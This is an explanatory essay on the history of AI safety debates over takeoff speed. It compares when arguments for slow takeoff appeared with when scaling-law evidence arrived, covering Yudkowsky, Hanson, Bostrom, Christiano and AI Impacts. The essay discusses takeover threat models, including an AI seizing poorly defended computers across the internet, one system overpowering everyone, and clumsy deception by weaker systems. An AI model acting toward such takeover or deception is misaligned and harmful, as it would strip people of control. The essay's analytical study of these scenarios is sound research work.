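# Did AI safety researchers come to expect slow takeoff before or after the scaling-law evidence?

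## What takeoff means and what comparing dates can show

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period when AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. Most accounts place it around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Tom Davidson sets the standard for AGI at a human professional's performance and says that many narrow systems working together could meet it.

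A takeoff that lasts years gives people time to watch weaker systems go wrong, correct their methods and use those systems to help with the next ones. A weekend is too short for that, and the first developer to go through such a fast takeoff may have no rivals left.

For about a decade, the best-known writers on the subject thought a takeoff lasting something like a weekend was likely. Between about 2016 and 2020, many AI safety researchers came to expect continuous progress instead, a view usually called "slow takeoff". A common explanation is that evidence persuaded them, in particular evidence that AI improves predictably with more computing power. Whether that explanation is right depends on whether the evidence came before the change in view. It also depends on what people meant by "slow" and "fast", because the meaning shifted during the same years.

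### The view of 2008 to 2014

The older view is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a mild form of it. Programmers at OpenAI use Codex, a model that writes code, and finish their work a little sooner, so the next model arrives a little sooner. Perhaps Codex does 1% of the work of making a new AI. A later system might do half, and an AGI could do all of it.

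Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, explained the principle with a bond in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). An investor who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth. In symbols, reinvesting replaces the straight line y = m·t with dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky used these equations only to argue that past trends are a poor guide to the future, because the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacked. He did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI.

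He forecast a "fast, local" jump in capability, meaning that within weeks or hours one system would become far more capable than everything else on Earth. Ten days later he relaxed the speed condition, writing that his argument would still hold if the jump took two years.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds on its own output should either die out or grow explosively, because steady growth at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected in the comments that m can take any value and that nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. The objection has force, because with m at 0.03 a year the same formula describes an ordinary economy growing at about 3%. But the equation was only part of Yudkowsky's case. He also noted that chimpanzees share some 95% of human DNA but have nothing like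 human technology, which he said "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence. And he argued that an AI that was improving slowly might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and gain thousands of times the hardware.

Yudkowsky thought takeoff could be abrupt even if none of its underlying causes jumped. He compared it to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron produces slightly fewer or slightly more than one further neutron on average. Over 10,000 generations, a rate of 0.9994 shrinks the neutron population to about a 400th of its size, while a rate of 1.0006 multiplies it by about 400.

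Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, was the main opponent, and he objected to the word "local". In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, Hanson (2010) compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works well because of countless details that nobody fully understands, so no planner with a brilliant theory could suddenly design a city far better than all others. He expected minds, like cities, to improve piecemeal.

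The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014), he defined takeoff as the period between a machine reaching human level and becoming radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as the effort going into the system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to rise once a human-level machine attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after "crossover", when the machine itself supplies most of the effort. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall at the same time, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

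The book's sympathetic readers used that guide, but even its author did not think the argument held, and asked why a human-level AI would get a sudden boost from reading the whole internet when its less capable predecessors would already have read most of it. So the fast view was prominent in 2014 but never unanimous.

### Slow by one test, fast by another

In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test in an essay called "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same pattern to estimates of past world output, checking whether each doubling in n years had come after a doubling in at most 4n years. It found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. By this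 standard, the last five thousand years of economic history would lead one to expect a slow takeoff, though even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by everyday standards.

Christiano's test covers what happens to the economy on the way to very powerful AI, while Bostrom's times what happens after human-level AI. The same path can therefore be labeled both slow and fast, as an invented example shows. It uses a simplification from Christiano's reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*: world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. In this example, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

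| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.6 | 118.7 | 11% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.8 | 147.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 113.4 | 226.0 | 54% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 340.2 | 456.1 | 102% |

Suppose world output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and doubles within a single year for the first time in the year after that. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Suppose also that all the AI output up to year 4 comes from systems below human level, that the first human-level machine appears at the end of that year, and that it makes itself superintelligent in three days. The same takeoff is then fast by Bostrom's test.

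The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the world economy would have grown by only about 26% in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. Under Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff even if AI had followed an unbroken trend throughout. Output can also lag behind ability because, as Davidson points out in a report for Open Philanthropy, bottlenecks may delay the economic effect of very capable systems.

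### Speed, continuity and three different curves

Speed is how steep a curve is, while continuity is how closely the curve follows its past trend. A discontinuity is a jump above that trend, usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has risen by two points a year and then rises by twenty in one year, that year brought ten years' worth of progress. If a quantity that has doubled every year doubles again, progress is continuous, even if the increase is large.

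Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "slow" to mean "continuous". The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes this complaint and suggests that a smooth takeoff could well arrive sooner in calendar time. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano presented slow takeoff as the view on which AI changes the world earlier. In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous because it treats the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable as fixed, when the two sides also disagree about that date.

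There is a further question of which curve is supposed to be continuous. Three matter here:

- loss, a model's average prediction error on text, where lower is better;
- abilities, meaning which tasks a system can actually do;
- economic impact, meaning what those abilities add to world output.

Smooth progress on one measure does not guarantee smooth progress on another. For example, an AI might attempt a 100-step job in which a single mistake ruins everything. If its error rate per step falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, its chance of finishing the job jumps from practically zero to 37% to 90%.

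Yudkowsky pressed this point against Christiano in 2021. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. He thought the step from abilities to impact was no safer. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little if regulators take the rest of the year. He expected ordinary economic growth of about 5% a year, up to an abrupt end. Christiano replied that developers will work directly on making AI useful, and that whatever people work on directly tends to improve steadily. That may be right, but it is an additional premise. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as model size, data or compute grows, describe the first curve, so inferring slow takeoff in Christiano's sense from them requires some such premise about each of the other two.

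### What the dates could show

According to the evidence-driven account, researchers moved to slow takeoff because new evidence favoured it. If so, their views should have changed after the evidence appeared, and those who changed their minds should cite it. The evidence should also actually favour slow takeoff over fast, since otherwise it should not have persuaded them.

One rival explanation is that researchers came to expect slow takeoff because of arguments that needed no new data. Hanson's comparison with cities, for example, doesn't depend on any machine learning experiment. An argument can also persuade people long after its publication, when somebody restates it better or a respected colleague adopts it.

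The other rival explanation is that the field's membership changed. If eight of ten researchers expect fast takeoff, and thirty newcomers join of whom six expect it, the share expecting fast takeoff falls from 80% to 35% without anyone changing their mind. Hanson offered some support for this explanation in a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, when he said that most senior AI researchers already thought a sudden jump very unlikely. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that he would like to see the poll. But if Hanson was right, a safety field that recruited from mainstream AI would have drifted towards slow takeoff through recruitment alone.

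Belief in slow takeoff also comes in degrees, so a researcher who "moved to slow takeoff" may still think a fast one is fairly likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, by then the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, still gave a fast one about one chance in three. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he recalled giving it 30% when he wrote his essay, and raised that to 40–50%. The increase doesn't show that he was moving towards Yudkowsky's view, because most of that probability went to scenarios close to the border between slow and fast takeoff as he defined them, and he had become more confident that the most abrupt scenarios were wrong.

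Comparing dates has limits, which can bias the comparison in different directions. Researchers share results within their laboratory and with friends outside it before publishing them. Someone whose view shifted six months before a paper came out may already have seen its graphs, so the relevant date is when that person could first have known the results.

People form beliefs before they write them down. An essay from 2018 shows that its author held the view by 2018, but the author may have held it for years. Dating a change of mind by publication therefore puts it too late, which can make it look as though the evidence came first when it did not.

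Comparing dates can help rule out a cause, but it can't prove one. Evidence that nobody had, even privately, when a researcher's view changed cannot have changed it. If a result did come first, the researcher may have read it but changed their mind for some other reason, or may cite it afterwards because it supports what they already thought.

Dates also don't show how strong any piece of evidence was. The usual measure of strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Suppose a researcher gives slow takeoff a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, and then sees a smooth curve of improving AI performance. If such a curve had a 90% chance of appearing under slow takeoff and a 60% chance under fast takeoff, the Bayes factor is 90/60, or 1.5. The odds become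 4.5 to 7, so the researcher should now give slow takeoff about a 39% chance. Going from 30% to 70% would take a factor of about 5.4, or more than four independent observations as strong as this one.

That calculation doesn't include when an observation was made. An observation from 2021 with a factor of ten would be a good reason to expect slow takeoff today, but it could not have persuaded anyone in 2018.

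## The written arguments for continuity, 2008 to 2018

The main arguments for slow takeoff were all public by the end of February 2018, and some dated from 2008. They were based on economic history, evolution and the record of past inventions. If that evidence was sufficient, researchers could have accepted slow takeoff without any new machine learning results.

### Economic arguments, 2008 and 2014

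*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about takeoff in 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and cut its costs enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that sets of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

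The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson did not think the team had lacked ideas, and he doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped it much. He argued that effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

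Engelbart's failure is weak evidence, because believers in recursive self-improvement would also have expected it from a team that could rewrite its software but not its brains. Yudkowsky said something similar at the time. He attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the first humans largely to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities.

Hanson's broader argument concerned how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and small when information leaks or competitors share standards. Life on Earth is an extreme case, since one form seems to have eliminated every other. The gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily by then. If that continues, the first group to build a thinking machine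 will soon have imitators. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added more, so they disagreed mainly about how much each one mattered.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected drastic change. Hanson's projection, which Yudkowsky argued against, had the economy doubling every month after the next great innovation, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. In November 2008, Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Moving from 1% to 10% requires a Bayes factor of 11.

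Hanson cited economists' work on innovation, the transitions to farming and industry, and the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away. He also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern of growth would not continue. Yudkowsky cited the first molecule that copied itself, and human evolution, in which roughly constant selection had kept producing improvements without each one taking exponentially longer. Hanson named hand-written code and the emulation of real human brains as feasible routes to machine intelligence, but did not mention training ever larger neural networks.

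In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) also discussed AI in economic terms, predicting that growth would accelerate, probably by at least a factor of ten, and that human wages would fall, probably to very low levels. Ten times today's growth of about 3% is 30%, a rate at which output doubles every 2.6 years. That rate became important in his 2018 essay, which described fast takeoff as growth going from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%.

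Christiano's 2014 forecast is consistent with either slow or fast takeoff, because "at least a factor of ten" could describe both. But wages can only fall if people and machines compete for the same work for some time, and Yudkowsky's scenario leaves little time for that. So Christiano probably already held a view similar to the one in his later essay.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Yudkowsky cited a new machine learning result, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence for his side of the dispute. The previous version of AlphaGo had used one neural network to suggest moves, another to judge positions, and a search through possible continuations of the game. AlphaGo Zero replaced the two networks with one and needed no human games. It played against itself repeatedly, learning from the outcomes which moves were likely to win, and was superhuman after three days.

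In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared AlphaGo Zero with Hanson's position as he remembered it. Hanson had expected the accumulated knowledge of each field to matter more than the design of the AI, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected AI to depend on components from many companies, but one laboratory was far ahead. Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any of the self-improvement that had been the core of Yudkowsky's argument in 2008. Yudkowsky had not foreseen such rapid progress himself, and wrote that he had lost money betting against it.

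Hanson replied that discovering one more simple and general tool proves little. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are simple too, and they beat people at particular tasks in many fields, but all such tools together have not come close to human-level AI. Most software problems need complicated combinations of tools. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas Hanson was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

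Yudkowsky was right that human knowledge was no barrier to progress in Go. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a company or a laboratory. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system but replied that humans still took centuries to learn it. Even so, someone on Hanson's side could have expected self-play to succeed in Go and fail in most of the economy, so the Bayes factor is modest, probably well short of the 11 needed to get from Hanson's estimate to Yudkowsky's.

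AlphaGo Zero appeared four months before the main essays of 2018, and the leading advocate of fast takeoff thought it supported his view. Anyone who moved towards slow takeoff that winter did so despite this evidence, or because they found Hanson's reply convincing.

Hanson also said the most informative evidence would be how complex a system must be to have broad abilities. By that standard, a simple network that keeps gaining abilities as it grows would count against his view, even though people often cite such growth as evidence for slow takeoff.

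### The base rate of sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* on 23 February 2018, a day before Christiano's essay. The group looked at sudden jumps in technology generally and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. A 2007 jump in computer chess equaled a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare, with around five verified cases. AI Impacts concluded that a large jump near AGI was unlikely unless AGI differs from other technologies in some relevant way.

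The page then covers eleven reasons why AGI might be different. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but still called the question open. It thought several failed because a new product usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. One of these reasons is that developers could copy an AGI cheaply, so the world might suddenly contain a great many. AI Impacts answered that a new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, and this causes no jump because most of them already have a player that is nearly as good.

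Another of the eleven is that steady technical progress might cross a threshold at which its value leaps. AI Impacts answered with an invented example. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reached only 100 would then spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to get past 500. The first such gun would be a leap in speed, but not a comparable leap in value for money, because it would also cost far more. So progress should be smoother in the things people pay for than in technical measures. This argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. If they didn't, they wouldn't have spent the extra money in advance, and the gain would come as a surprise.

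On recursive self-improvement, the page says that feedback loops are common but very rarely become a dominant force in the world. This is another base-rate argument, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks this loop is exceptional without examining the loop itself. According to the page, however, a quantitative model that pointed to very fast growth could make the argument from recursive self-improvement strong.

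Two of the eleven reasons concern computing hardware. One is that human brains are larger than those of related species, so more hardware might bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helps that much, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approach AGI. The other is that intelligence might depend on a single algorithm. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be that algorithm and lack only hardware. AI Impacts notes that some people expect continuous progress if this is true, while others expect a jump. The page includes no measurements of how networks improve with size, which would have been useful here, even though AI Impacts last revised it in May 2020.

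### Christiano's core argument

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for slow takeoff from two premises. The first is that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the incredibly intelligent one would. If both are true, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that AI has already changed enormously. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this pattern well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

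Both premises can hold even if an AI that is nearly as good arrives only a month before the better one, but Christiano's test for slow takeoff requires years. World output has to double in four years, which takes average growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the first self-sustaining nuclear pile also had a predecessor that was almost good enough, one hour earlier. Christiano therefore needs a further assumption about how slowly developers move from the worse version to the better one.

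Much of the essay responds to arguments that AI will be an exception. Yudkowsky and Christiano went through these responses section by section in 2021.

Fast takeoff might happen if AI lacks only one key insight and everything else is already in place. Christiano replied that this situation has been uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications so far had depended relatively little on key insights. This is one of the few places where he appealed to AI's own history. That history is open to dispute, as Yudkowsky's later appeal to AlphaGo shows.

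A related idea is that takeoff would begin when AI crosses a universality threshold, above which a system can learn almost anything given enough time and below which it gets stuck on unfamiliar problems. Christiano answered that if universality is so valuable, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early. The first universal systems would therefore be weak in other ways, and crossing the threshold would not by itself transform the world. He thought that developers could already build universal AIs in 2018 but did not bother because the systems would be extremely slow. He left out the argument for that claim as too complicated, and said his case did not depend on it.

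Christiano makes the same form of argument about self-improvement as in his core argument: before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Suppose an AI takes over a share f of the work of AI research and does it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so it goes twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Research does pass through a mediocre stage, as Christiano says, but the length of that stage depends on how quickly f rises, which his argument does not establish.

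Scaling up a trained model could also cause a jump if someone suddenly spent far more on training than anyone had before. Christiano answered that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum six months earlier. The cheaper AI could only transform the world, but its owner would enjoy six months of absurd profits. Investors would therefore fund each intermediate system as soon as it was worth having, which is the timing the core argument requires.

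This argument is also the closest the essay comes to a claim about scaling. It assumes that half the money buys an AI that is not much worse, and that investors can tell in advance what the cheaper system will be able to do. A measured relation between compute and performance would be relevant to both assumptions. Christiano defended them by pointing to the profits at stake, which may explain why investors would want the cheaper system but don't show whether it would work.

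### The chimp argument, step by step

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for fast takeoff. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimp brains and appear to work in much the same way, yet only humans have science and industry. If a modest change had such a large effect there, a modest change to an AI might too. Developers can also enlarge an AI far faster than evolution enlarged the brain. Just before the change, the AI might have as little economic value as a chimp.

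Christiano answered that natural selection had not been favouring the abilities in question. Suppose a breeder selects horses for speed over fifty generations and then switches to jumping. Jumping ability may improve dramatically in the first few generations because the breeder has not yet made the easy improvements. This rapid progress results from the change of goal, and is little evidence that jumping ability tends to improve suddenly. Similarly, selection did little to favour technology, science or the accumulation of culture among the ancestors of chimps, because those abilities mainly benefit whole groups and later generations, while selection acts on individuals in the present. AI developers, by contrast, will aim at usefulness all along, so Christiano expected usefulness to improve steadily.

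AI Impacts had published a shorter version of the idea the day before. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had already argued in their earlier debate that the human advantage over chimps was only a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture.

Christiano added that the chimp comparison can provide only limited evidence for fast takeoff. Suppose that intelligence improves smoothly when something optimizes for it, and let p be the probability that evolution was optimizing for something else, as he described. If evolution was optimizing for something else, an abrupt human advance is roughly what one would expect. The advance therefore has a probability of at least about p under the smooth hypothesis and at most 1 under the rival hypothesis, so the Bayes factor in favour of fast takeoff is at most about 1/p.

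If a reader gives Christiano's story a 50% chance, the factor is at most 2, which could raise a 30% belief in fast takeoff to 46%. If the reader gives the story a 10% chance, the factor is at most 10, which could raise the same belief to 81%. How strongly the comparison supports fast takeoff therefore depends on how plausible the reader finds the story before considering the human case.

In November 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo split that story into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimise for whatever makes their AIs more capable. He focused on culture because absorbing and building on other people's knowledge is a large part of intellectual work.

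The first claim requires that simple changes could have made chimps much better at accumulating culture, and that selection did not favor them. Christiano explained why it might not have. But the evidence that such changes existed is the human case itself, which also fits another explanation. Perhaps cultural ability is of little use until several parts are in place, such as language, memory and the habit of teaching, and then becomes valuable all at once. Steady selection for culture would then have produced little for a long time, followed by a sudden gain. An AI project that aimed at the same ability from the beginning might also make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

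The second claim is open to doubt because developers can only select for what they notice. A company that tunes its models on exam questions may never find out that a small change would let the models learn from months of experience on a job. That ability would then go unused, as culture did for chimps, until somebody tested for it. Christiano's defenders can reply that developers do not need to be clever, as long as they keep choosing the more useful system. That reply covers improvements that make a system more useful straight away, but not those that help only in combination.

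Yudkowsky raised a different objection in 2021, that whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that some small changes to a brain bring very wide abilities. Christiano can accept this and still expect developers to find weaker versions of those abilities first, but that expectation rests on his core argument, which the chimp case does not independently support. His answer to the chimp argument greatly weakens the best-known case for fast takeoff, but it is not positive evidence that AI will improve smoothly.

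In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo wrote that he ended up slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He called the arguments speculative and said they covered only a small part of what should decide the question. He was also disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little engagement. By then, the first scaling laws for language models and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, were both public. Ngo's small shift came from thinking about evolution, and it went in the opposite direction from the shift described in the evidence-driven account.

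### Which arguments needed new evidence

None of the arguments for continuity described here depends on measurements of how neural networks improve with size. AI Impacts' reply about hardware and Christiano's argument about investors come close, but both are based on the incentives of developers and investors, which an economist could have worked out in 2008. The success of deep learning may have made readers more receptive to these arguments, perhaps by making it easier to imagine AI improving through larger budgets. But that would be a much weaker connection than the evidence-driven account suggests.

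The table gives the earliest statement found for each argument, the evidence its author offered, and whether the argument could have been made in 2008.

| Argument | Earliest statement found | Evidence cited | Possible in 2008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful tools need thousands of small insights from many people | Hanson, November 2008 | Engelbart's team | Yes |
| Information leaks keep any one group from getting far ahead | Hanson, November 2008 | Farming and industry | Yes |
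| One more simple tool says little about AGI | Hanson, October 2017 | Earlier general tools, such as sorting and linear regression | Yes, though AlphaGo Zero prompted it |
| Large jumps are rare in technology | AI Impacts, 23 February 2018 | About five verified jumps worth more than ten years | Yes, given the same historical research |
| Extra effort smooths out valuable thresholds | AI Impacts, 23 February 2018 | Economic reasoning, with some support from the cost of nuclear weapons | Yes |
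| Extra hardware will already be in use before AGI | AI Impacts, 23 February 2018 | Developers' incentives | Yes |
| Evolution was not selecting for technology or science | AI Impacts, 23 February 2018; fuller version by Christiano a day later | Reasoning about natural selection | Yes |
| A slightly worse AI comes first and has almost as much impact | Christiano, 24 February 2018 | The general history of technology | Yes |
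| AI is unlikely to lack one key insight | Christiano, 24 February 2018 | The history of technology and of AI applications | Partly, with a shorter record of AI |
| Designers will obtain universality early, in weak systems | Christiano, 24 February 2018 | Designers' incentives | Yes |
| Mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement | Christiano, 24 February 2018 | None beyond the core argument | Yes |
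| Somebody will train a cheaper, slightly worse model first | Christiano, 24 February 2018 | Investors' incentives | Yes |

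## What researchers said at the time about changing their minds

The dates of the 2018 essays show when people could first have read them, but not when the arguments persuaded anyone. Between 2018 and 2020, some researchers and forum readers wrote down whether their view of takeoff had changed, and sometimes why. Those who explained their own change cited an argument or the lack of a good reply to one. Most of them had made up their minds before January 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling laws for language models.

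### First reactions in 2018

Neither of the main authors thought in February 2018 that the field already shared their view. Christiano announced his essay in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that many people in the AI safety community strongly disagreed with him, and that he did not feel he understood their position. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, wrote in its *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* (2018) that the debate had been disappointing in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind. She found none of the arguments for a sudden jump very compelling. But many people who had thought about the question still gave a local takeoff a substantial probability, so she suspected she was missing something.

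Several readers of Christiano's post said in the comments how it had affected them. One had moved towards continuity, mainly because of the section on chimpanzees, which pointed out something the reader had not noticed before: how little evolution had been selecting chimps for general intelligence. The same reader had thought that "slow takeoff" meant underestimating how much AI could eventually gain, and now saw that a slow takeoff was compatible with large eventual gains. Another commenter had usually heard slow takeoff mentioned with a vague suggestion that existing institutions would cope. For readers like these, part of the change was in how they understood the term. They had rejected a version of slow takeoff that Christiano did not believe in either, and they could accept his version while still expecting AI to transform the world very quickly.

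A third reader found Christiano more convincing than Hanson had been in the 2008 debate, but could not point to an obvious difference between their positions. Christiano replied that Hanson made many more detailed claims, such as that minds are messy and have lots of parts. Christiano disagreed with many of those claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument. In this one case, an old conclusion persuaded a reader after a new author removed the premises that put people off.

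One commenter, who already knew Christiano's basic view, moved in the opposite direction. They had expected such a careful post to be more convincing than it was, so they took it as evidence against continuity. This reasoning is sound. Suppose a reader gives continuity a 40% chance and thinks the post is equally likely to impress or disappoint them. If an impressive post would raise their estimate to 50%, a disappointing one should lower it to 30%. Otherwise they could predict which way the post would move them on average, and should have moved already. Christiano agreed that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

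Yudkowsky did not change his mind. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018) reproduces his first response to Grace's post. He was grateful to her for raising the level of the debate but thought many steps of the argument needed more detail. For instance, he did not see why it mattered that evolution had not been selecting for scientific ability, given that early humans had still become good at science so quickly.

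### Waiting for a rebuttal

In April 2019, fourteen months after the two essays appeared, a LessWrong reader asked where the rebuttals were. The reader had found no convincing reply, and no reply longer than a comment from an established researcher. As time passed without one, the reader thought it less likely that the supporters of fast takeoff were right after all. Another reader basically accepted the arguments for slow takeoff but had not fully changed their mind, because many people still believed in a fast one.

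Both of these readers had been holding back out of deference to others, and the first was deferring less as the months passed. This could change their views without any new developments in AI. It was a questionable reason to change them, though, because researchers who are short of time can leave an argument unanswered whether or not they have a good answer. Yudkowsky had said in his first comments that he hoped to write up his objections soon, but his detailed response came only in the 2021 exchange with Christiano.

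The clearest statements come from the end of that year, when LessWrong held a review of posts from 2018 and users nominated the ones they had found most valuable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, nominated Christiano's post because it had moved him "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". He nominated Grace's companion post for the same reason, and a second user supported him. Someone else called Christiano's arguments one of the most important conceptual advances in AI safety in the last few years, and wrote that they had significantly shifted many people's opinions.

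Two other nominators gave much of the credit to a diagram that a reader drew in the comments under Christiano's post. It contained no data and showed the two kinds of takeoff as two curves. One nominator called it the best summary of how their view had changed, and said the post had helped them picture the period before AGI and changed how they talked about it. When the diagram first appeared, another commenter complained that its vertical axis was undefined and its horizontal axis had no dates.

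These nominations date from about 2 December 2019, seven weeks before OpenAI's scaling-law paper of 23 January 2020. OpenAI's staff must have known of the results earlier, but this matters little here because the nominators credited posts from February 2018. However, a call for nominations attracts people who liked a post, and readers who did not change their minds had no reason to write anything. The nominations therefore show that the essays changed some minds and roughly when, but not how many.

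### New arguments and old beliefs

Other writers described a change in the field as a whole. Early in 2019 Richard Ngo, who called himself a newcomer with a limited perspective, wrote in an online discussion that a greater share of safety researchers seemed to expect a slow takeoff than before. He also saw less interest in recursive self-improvement and more in what happens when hardware scales up, a year before the scaling-law paper. He offered three possible explanations, which could all be partly true:

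- newcomers had joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own;
- some of the original proponents had changed their minds;
- readers had misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these were mainly responsible for everything he had noticed.

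Another participant thought that successes in narrow AI had shifted the emphasis away from recursive self-improvement. If an AI needed 500 mental abilities to take over the world, people would probably have to build one that could develop most of them itself. If it needed only five, people could build all five directly, and recursive self-improvement would no longer be essential. This participant did cite results in machine learning, but those results help explain why people talked less about self-improvement and are little evidence about whether takeoff would be slow. A dangerous AI that needs fewer abilities could arrive with less warning, which is close to what Yudkowsky had concluded from AlphaGo Zero.

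Tom Adamczewski described the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (May 2019), based on work he had done at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. He wrote that much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on the assumption of a sudden jump. Without a jump, it is harder to see how a single system could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. People could also learn from the failures of weaker systems, including clumsy attempts at deception. Adamczewski wrote that arguments without this assumption had recently become prominent. Christiano and Grace still thought that AIs with the wrong goals were the main danger, but expected human values to lose influence gradually as such AIs spread through the economy. Other authors were more worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value.

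Adamczewski said it was often unclear which of these arguments motivated which people. The arguments in circulation can change without anyone's beliefs changing, and two readers suggested how. One thought that people who worried mainly about misuse had surely existed in 2010 but had only later been counted as part of the community. The other had the impression that many who worked on AI because of a possible sudden jump had always thought it less than 50% likely, and prepared for it because it would be so bad. Such a person could have put the chance of a jump at 20% in both 2014 and 2019, while the literature went from treating it as the main scenario to treating it as one of several.

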